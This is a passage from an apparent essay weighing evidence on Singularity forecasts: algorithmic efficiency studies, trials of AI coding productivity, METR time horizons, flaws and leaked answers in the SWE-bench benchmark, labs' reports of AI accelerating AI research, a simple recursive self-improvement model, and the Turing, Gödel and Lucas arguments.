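All these studies estimate progress from the records of finished models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the innovations themselves. They wanted to explain the total gain found in the 2024 language study, which they put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same error. Most of the differences were small:

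- A newer version of the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input gave a gain of 17 per cent.
- A newer way of telling the network the order of the words gave 44 per cent.
- Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation, and not after it, gave 87 per cent.
- Newer schedules for changing the step size during training gave less than 5 per cent.
- Adam, a rule that adapts the step size for each weight, gave less than a twofold gain over a simpler rule.

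The gains did not multiply in the way researchers usually assume. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, they expected efficiency to fall 3.55-fold, but it fell only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who tests parts one at a time will therefore overestimate what each contributed.

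They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older network that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The transformer was only 7.9 times more efficient at this scale. Including other researchers' estimates for better training text, better ways of dividing text into units, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time brought the total gain to about 76 times, which is almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

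To find the rest, they trained each type of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. The reducible part of the error fell in proportion to *F*^−0.093 for the modern transformer and *F*^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *F* is the training computation. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *F*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *F*^0.39. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

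The other innovation that depends on scale is a rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any added computation into a larger network. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase network size and the amount of text in roughly equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes more computation as the largest models grow.

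Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets of about 10²² operations, the move from LSTMs to transformers produced a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they tested a 2.6-fold gain. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, which suits factors that multiply, 88 per cent of the gain depends on scale.

In every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two innovations that depend on scale accounted for most of the progress. The total is much less certain. The researchers extended their curves to computing budgets roughly a hundred thousand times larger than those in their experiments. An earlier version of their paper gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured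 results at small scale. Few researchers have worked on training large LSTMs well, so better tuning might also reduce the transformer's advantage.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

Forecasters often multiply separate growth rates for hardware and algorithms. *From AGI to ASI (2026)*, for example, multiplies a yearly factor of 3 for algorithms by two other factors, 1.5 and 2.5, and rounds the result down to tenfold. This method works if an algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the factor for algorithms depends on how much computation a developer has.

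By one estimate, a decade of algorithmic progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles in performance every two years. At the frontier, the same innovations raised efficiency by a factor of thousands. The transformer was a software invention, but developers needed far more hardware to get most of its benefit.

The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger transformers without changing their design, their efficiency does not rise when compared with an ordinary transformer, but it seems to rise by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs of equal ability, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

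Ordinary algorithms behave in a similar way. Sherry and Thompson found that better algorithms made nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most like a given one, 15 times faster for a hundred items and about four million times faster for a hundred million. Faster computers let people attempt bigger problems, where better algorithms save the most computation. Advances in hardware and software therefore reinforced each other, and a critic who credits one at the expense of the other misses much of how computing has improved.

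*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the simple multiplication is wrong and offers an extreme alternative. Ability might be min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training computation. Better algorithms would then help only while *A* is below *T*, after which developers would need more computation to benefit from further improvements.

The same paper also suggests a different explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for methods suited to that. If hardware had stopped improving, they might have looked harder for methods that save computation at any scale. The experiments cannot settle this, because they test only the innovations that people made. They show that past rates are an unreliable guide to what would happen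 if the supply of computation stopped growing.

### Does software stand still?

Neural networks and about half of the textbook algorithm families have improved as hardware advanced, contrary to the claim that software stands still. Even the factor of 20 at small scale is a gain of 35 per cent a year, close to the rate in Kurzweil's example. Dividing the 22,000-fold estimate by ten, as Whitfill's correction suggests, still leaves efficiency doubling about once a year. The critics are right that progress is uneven. Some of it also required more hardware, and some came from better training text, which is an improvement in the data more than in the program.

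Lanier, however, mainly complained that large programs break easily and are hard to change, and efficiency figures measure neither fault. A developer who halves the computation needed to score 90 per cent on a test still has a program that fails the other 10 per cent. Grace similarly notes that a speech recognition program's accuracy in set conditions is easier to measure than the range of conditions in which it works well. She expects the easily measured qualities to improve faster, so the figures probably overstate the progress that users care about.

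Measures of efficiency can also understate progress. Some of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested save little computation but make training much less likely to fail. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without reducing the computation needed for its original training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are also hard to judge by efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would, but these models also use more computation to run.

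New abilities are the hardest to include, because the method needs an older program that can reach the same result. If the older program stops improving before it gets there, no amount of computation is enough, and the ratio is undefined. Nobody can calculate how much more efficiently a language model writes an essay than a 1980s expert system, because the expert system could not write one. Human-level AI would also have to do things that no earlier program had done with any amount of computation, so the decline in computation needed for known results is only indirect evidence about when it will arrive.

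## Trials and field records of AI that writes software

Efficiency figures leave out new abilities such as writing software, which matters more than most to the forecast of a Singularity because AI could use it to build better AI. Language models can write working code, but how much they speed up programming is harder to establish, because programmers who use AI differ from those who don't, and because they choose which jobs to give it.

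### The 2025 trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

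The researchers estimated

*S* = (mean time with AI allowed) / (mean time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value would mean that AI saved time. The result was +0.19: jobs took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that.

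The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists who saw the design predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent. The programmers were reasonably good at forecasting which jobs would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. This is a reason for caution about any evidence that rests on programmers' impressions, including Kurzweil's memory of how large his teams used to be.

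Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of the tools, and they knew their projects so well that help made little difference. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's suggestions were often unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up what the AI produced. Lanier also located the trouble with software in large old programs, so the trial tested AI where his complaint is strongest. The trial used models from early 2025 and does not show how much AI helps with new programs or unfamiliar code.

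### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR 2026). They cover 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 newcomers, they took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so either saving could be due to chance.

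METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and jobs for which AI was most useful. More programmers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the jobs he was randomly assigned to do without AI.

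Tossing a coin to decide which jobs are done with AI gives a fair comparison only for the jobs submitted to the trial. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of a programmer's jobs and 60 per cent on the other half, and that all the jobs take equally long by hand. The overall saving is 35 per cent, but if the programmer submits only the first half, the measured saving will be 10 per cent, however many jobs the trial includes. The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports that he held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI.

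Timing the tasks had also become difficult, because some programmers did other work while an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, worked on the task. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the time savings that the trial missed because of selection. The overall time saving is about 6 per cent in the data, and about 20 per cent under assumptions chosen to favour AI. The second trial therefore gives weak evidence that AI had stopped slowing experienced programmers down, and almost none about how much it helped the keenest users.

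### A company that set out to double its output

Company records include those keenest users, but the records don't come from randomized trials. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which he chose to measure by pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's programmers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

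The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. In simplified form, their preferred model is

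log *y* = α + μ + β₁*A* + β₂ log(1 + *C*)

where *y* is a programmer's pull requests in a month, α is that person's usual level and μ covers whatever affected everyone that month. *A* is 1 if the programmer is using AI and 0 otherwise, and *C* is the number of lines AI has written for that person so far. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 per cent. By April 2026, the start and the accumulated use together predicted a factor of 1.46.

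The researchers' main estimate is 1.46, but its size is uncertain. Productive programmers build up *C* faster, so some of the apparent effect of using AI may reflect how productive they already were. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, put the average effect at 14 and 18 per cent. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

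The study found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the opposite of what would happen if programmers told to produce more pull requests had split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) dating from 2022 or later, and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. The weaker result for older repositories agrees with METR's first trial, which used old projects.

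The company paid for unlimited AI and pushed its staff to use it, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Monthly spending per programmer on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months.

### Where the gain is lost

Pull requests are an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from first drafts to finished releases. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. It then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

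| Measure of output | Level after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, the figure people often quote from this study, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases. People who adopt a new tool may also be entering a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23 per cent, far less than AI did.

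Part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may reflect wordy code, since AI tends to use more lines than a person for the same job. The rest fits what economists call a weak link, because someone still has to decide what to build, check the changes and prepare the release, and writing code faster does not speed up those jobs. By Brooks's arithmetic, if writing code had been about 23 per cent of the work, cutting the time it takes to zero would multiply output by 1.3.

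Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula, in which code *X* and human effort *H* combine to make output *Y*. With equal weights it is

*Y* = (½*X*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/*s*, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one ingredient can replace the other. They estimate *s* at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Start with *X* and *H* both equal to 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are for illustration, but whenever *s* is below 1, output has a ceiling that only more human effort can lift. Software also passes through several such stages, and each one absorbs part of the gain from the stage before.

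Review is one of these stages, and it came under strain at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though faults that take longer to appear would not show up in that measure.

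AI research shows some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap in review rates between those and pull requests with traces of AI was 8 percentage points. The gap disappears after an adjustment for who contributed the code, so AI may not have caused it.

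More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new applications across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. These marketplaces also do not include software that companies write for their own use, including the software AI laboratories use to build AI.

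### How long a task can a model complete?

The trials and field records all measure people working with AI. For the Singularity it matters more what a model can do alone. METR measures this with the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit the curve

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

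where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, β is the steepness, and σ is the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' scale. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new horizon estimates based on 228 tasks. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many programmers used in the 2025 trial, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days. The old set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

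The tasks then became too easy. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other 26 times were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains how this affected the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, researchers cannot tell where its success rate drops to one half. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she considered that too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

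Even a reliable time horizon does not translate directly into working hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the people it timed to new employees or freelancers, who know little about the project. The programmers in the 2025 trial had years of knowledge that let them work faster. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the answers. Models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result.

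A newer set of tasks addresses some of these faults. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test resembles Brooks's essential work because it is mostly deciding what to test and how.

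### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Time horizons depend on programs that score the answers, and these programs can be wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source programs. A model tries to repair each fault, and the project's own tests check the repair. Developers used the scores to advertise new models until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe the audit behind that decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that their training text had included the answers.

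Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith believe that human-level AI is impossible, and they use the audit to argue that test scores are poor evidence of ability. Leaked answers do make a model look better than it is, but tests that reject correct work make it look worse. About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the set, are flawed. If none of these could be solved without leaked answers, the highest score a model could earn without them would be about 84 per cent, and the best models were already near 80. At that level the test could no longer distinguish a model that programs better from one that has memorised more.

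SWE-bench Pro includes private code from companies to make it harder to memorise. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that its tasks are also longer and harder, so the difference in scores can't be taken as a measure of memorisation. They also concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. The field studies support this, but they also suggest that companies run short of careful review.

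### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have records of real work, which are not exposed to leaks as public tests are, but the companies choose which records to publish. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code grow many times faster than finished software, so the share of code is a weak measure of progress.

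OpenAI's figures are more useful, since they include failures. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the numbers OpenAI published in November. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a model's training but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code to run models for users.

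By these figures, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks that take about two to four hours or less, while the equivalent figure on METR's chart had passed 16 hours in May. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the charts do not describe everyday work at OpenAI. However, the in-house rates are difficult to compare over time, because researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which hides some of the progress. The success rate also more than doubled in about eight months, which is a fast improvement.

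OpenAI's researchers said that the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people. But their daily use of agents had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher, and by October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth a day. If agents could replace researchers' work one for one, progress would have become several times faster. But on OpenAI's version of an index that combines many tests, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024.

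Anthropic appears to have sped up more. It let METR inspect its internal data from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's 5 November report. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave those guesses very little weight, which is consistent with the results of its own 2025 trial.

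This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. The measure covers tasks that are easy to score, where models do best, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on models Anthropic has not released. Including them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away.

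### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether such an extrapolation is reasonable depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But later discoveries usually take more work than earlier ones. A common way to express this is

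*E* = *K*^*r*

where *E* is the efficiency of the software, *K* is all the research effort so far, and *r* measures how well research pays. Each doubling of *K* multiplies *E* by 2^*r*.

In this example, *K* starts at 1 and the AI researchers at first supply one unit of effort a year. The first doubling of *K* takes one unit, and therefore a year. The next three need two, four and eight units, but the researchers become more productive in the meantime. To keep the sums simple, the table updates their speed only after each doubling.

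| Doubling of research effort | Years if each doubling triples efficiency | Years if it doubles efficiency | Years if it raises efficiency by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Third | 0.44 | 1 | 1.78 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 1 | 2.37 |

In the first case *r* is about 1.6, and every doubling takes two thirds as long as the one before. The times never add up to more than three years, however many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite within three years. No real process does that, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the formula stopped it. In the last case *r* is about 0.6. The software keeps improving, but more and more slowly, because each doubling of effort takes a third longer than the last. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where each doubling of effort exactly doubles efficiency. This makes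 the proportionality that Chalmers's third step needs more precise.

A twofold speed-up at Anthropic does not show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. AI tools could double the pace of research once, and research could then become harder more quickly than the tools improve. A high rate of algorithmic progress does not settle the question either, because the number of researchers and their computing power were also growing. An estimate of *r* has to compare the gain in efficiency with the growth in effort over the same period. The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, but people at OpenAI still supply most of the main ideas. As long as they do, human researchers are a weak link of the kind that Demirer and colleagues found in ordinary software.

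### The supply of computing power

Even if AI replaced the people, computing power for experiments might still limit progress. AI researchers learn by training models and measuring the results, and a thousand times as many researchers cannot run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. The formula for code and human effort shows how much this could matter. Let *X* now be the work of AI researchers and *H* the computing power available for experiments, again with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25. If each doubling of effort triples efficiency, the first doubling takes a year as before. The second then takes about 1.6 years and the third about 3.2, compared with 0.67 and 0.44 in the table, so progress slows even though *r* is well above 1.

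The elasticity of 0.25 comes from ordinary software projects, and the elasticity for AI research could be quite different. A higher elasticity would weaken the objection, and there are reasons to expect some substitution. Good researchers choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. OpenAI's agents already do best at monitoring training, where stopping early saves the most. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. This efficiency helps less with discoveries that show their value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Testing these at full size uses much of the available computing power, however clever the researcher is.

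OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of their team's computing power, so they regard computing power as somewhat harder to spare than colleagues. These answers are opinions, though, and programmers have misjudged the value of AI before.

METR looked for possible bottlenecks inside Anthropic and saw no sign that computing power, algorithms or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. It changed its mind about them several times during the work and has no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed this analysis from the public report.

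## Proofs of what no Turing machine can do, and the argument from Gödel

For some problems, no program gives the right answer in every case, however fast the computer is or however long the program runs. Church and Turing proved this in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and nobody seriously disputes the proofs. The third objection to the Singularity combines these proofs with the claim that people can solve such problems, and nearly all the disagreement is about that claim.

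### The halting problem

If a program eventually stops, you can find that out by running it and waiting. But waiting can't show that a program never stops, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

To prove that no program solves the halting problem, assume that one does and derive a contradiction:

1. Every program is a finite text, so a program can take the text of another program as its input, or even its own text.
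2. Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program P and any input *x*, H always finishes and correctly reports whether P stops on *x*.
3. It is then easy to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own text. If H reports that P stops, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P runs forever, D stops at once.
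4. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops on this input, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops.
5. Either way H is wrong about D, which contradicts step 2. So no program like H exists.

Turing's paper used a closely related problem, and later textbooks gave the proof this form. The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so it covers a trained network as well as a hand-written program. It doesn't depend on H's speed either, so faster hardware makes no difference.

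The result rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program and input. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop. And for any one program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though perhaps nobody knows which.

The same limit appears in logic. The mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is provable. Church and Turing showed that there is none. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, explains that automated proof is still possible. Within a fixed formal system, an algorithm can work through every possible proof and will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the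 search may go on forever. AI can make the search much quicker by suggesting promising steps, but no procedure is guaranteed to settle every question.

### What the Church-Turing thesis adds

Kurzweil calls the objection "the criticism from the Church-Turing thesis", but the limit comes from the theorems. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, even if the thesis is false. The thesis extends this result to every mechanical procedure, including those a person carries out with pencil and paper. Without the thesis, a critic could hope for some other step-by-step method that Turing overlooked. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, point out that the many models of computation proposed since the 1930s have all turned out to be equivalent to the Turing machine.

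The Church-Turing thesis makes the objection harder to defend. If the thesis is true and people can solve the halting problem, they do not do so by following a fixed procedure, so the critic has to claim that people have some insight that no set of rules could capture. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), by contrast, uses the thesis to explain why some experts think human-level intelligence is a special threshold. A person with unlimited time and paper can calculate exactly what a universal Turing machine can, and such a machine can run any program.

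Kurzweil is also wrong about how many unsolvable problems there are. He writes that Turing showed there are as many unsolvable problems as solvable ones, and that each kind is countably infinite, meaning one could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. He is right that the solvable problems are countable, because each has a program that solves it, programs are finite texts, and one can list all finite texts in order of length.

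The collection of all problems, however, is too large to list. This is true even of problems that ask a yes-or-no question about every whole number, such as whether it is prime. Given any list of such problems, we can define a new one whose answer for each number *n* is the opposite of the *n*th problem's answer for *n*. The new problem differs from every problem on the list, so no list is complete. The solvable problems can be listed, so the collection that remains after removing them is still too large to list, and in this sense nearly all problems are unsolvable.

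Most unsolvable problems have no finite description, so nobody could ever pose them. Among the problems that can be stated in a given formal language, the solvable and the unsolvable are both countable, so Kurzweil's claim is correct for those. His mistake does not affect his reply to the objection.

### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose start from an earlier result, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any theory F that meets three conditions:

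- F is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- F is mechanically listable, so a program could print all its theorems one after another.
- F contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For every such theory there is a statement of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.

All three conditions matter. In standard logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement. The collection of all true statements of arithmetic is consistent and settles every arithmetical question, but no program can list it. A theory of addition alone can be complete, and a program can decide every statement in it.

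Gödel gave a number to every statement and every proof, which let him turn claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when the formal system F does not prove G. If F did prove G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a routine calculation that F can carry out. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to show that F cannot disprove G either. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated statement for which consistency is enough.

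The halting problem leads to a similar result. Any claim that a program stops, or never stops, can be written as a statement of arithmetic. Suppose a listable theory proved only true claims of this kind and settled all of them. A program could then solve the halting problem by printing theorems until it reached either "P stops on *x*" or "P never stops on *x*". No program can solve the halting problem, so any listable theory that proves only true claims of this kind must leave some of them unsettled.

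Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent theory of this kind, with a little more arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency. F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

### Can people solve what machines cannot?

Kurzweil answers the simple version of the objection by saying that people cannot solve every case of an unsolvable problem either. Turing had made much the same point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that mathematicians had proved that every machine has limits, but people had only asserted that the human mind has none.

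Goldbach's conjecture illustrates how great an ability the objection attributes to people. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested, in effect, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test each of these numbers in turn and stop if it finds an exception. Anyone who could solve the halting problem would know at once whether that program stops, and so whether Goldbach was right. Mathematicians worked on the conjecture for more than two centuries without settling it.

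Kurzweil also claims that guessing and rules of thumb are themselves algorithms. A critic who thinks human insight is not algorithmic will not accept this, but Kurzweil's reply does not depend on it, because the critic has still not identified a person who can solve the problem in every case.

In *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, Muraleedharan (2022) tries to name a question that people can answer and Turing machines cannot: "Is your memory infinite?" A program that checked its tape square by square would never finish. A program that just printed "yes" would be right on a Turing machine but wrong on a machine with a long finite tape. But the mathematician who defined the Turing machine knows that its tape is unlimited.

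But the mathematician knows this only because it is part of the definition. He has not inspected the tape, and a program given the definition could draw the same conclusion. If someone secretly replaced the tape with a finite one, the mathematician would be wrong too. The question also has one fixed answer for any given machine, whereas an undecidable problem is an infinite set of questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case.

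### Lucas's argument

J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, gave the objection a much better form. He did not need people to solve the halting problem. He claimed only that, given any particular machine, a person could find one truth that the machine could not produce:

1. A machine works by fixed rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some listable theory F.
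2. If F is consistent and has enough arithmetic, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel statement G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and so is not that machine.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas treats this as a contest in which his opponent describes a machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel statement. Adding that statement to the machine's axioms does not help the opponent, because the resulting machine has a new Gödel statement.

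The weak step is step 3, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already explained why in *Minds and Machines* (1960), in reply to an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's proof shows a person that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent. If F contained everything a human mathematician could prove, it would probably be far too complicated for anyone to check.

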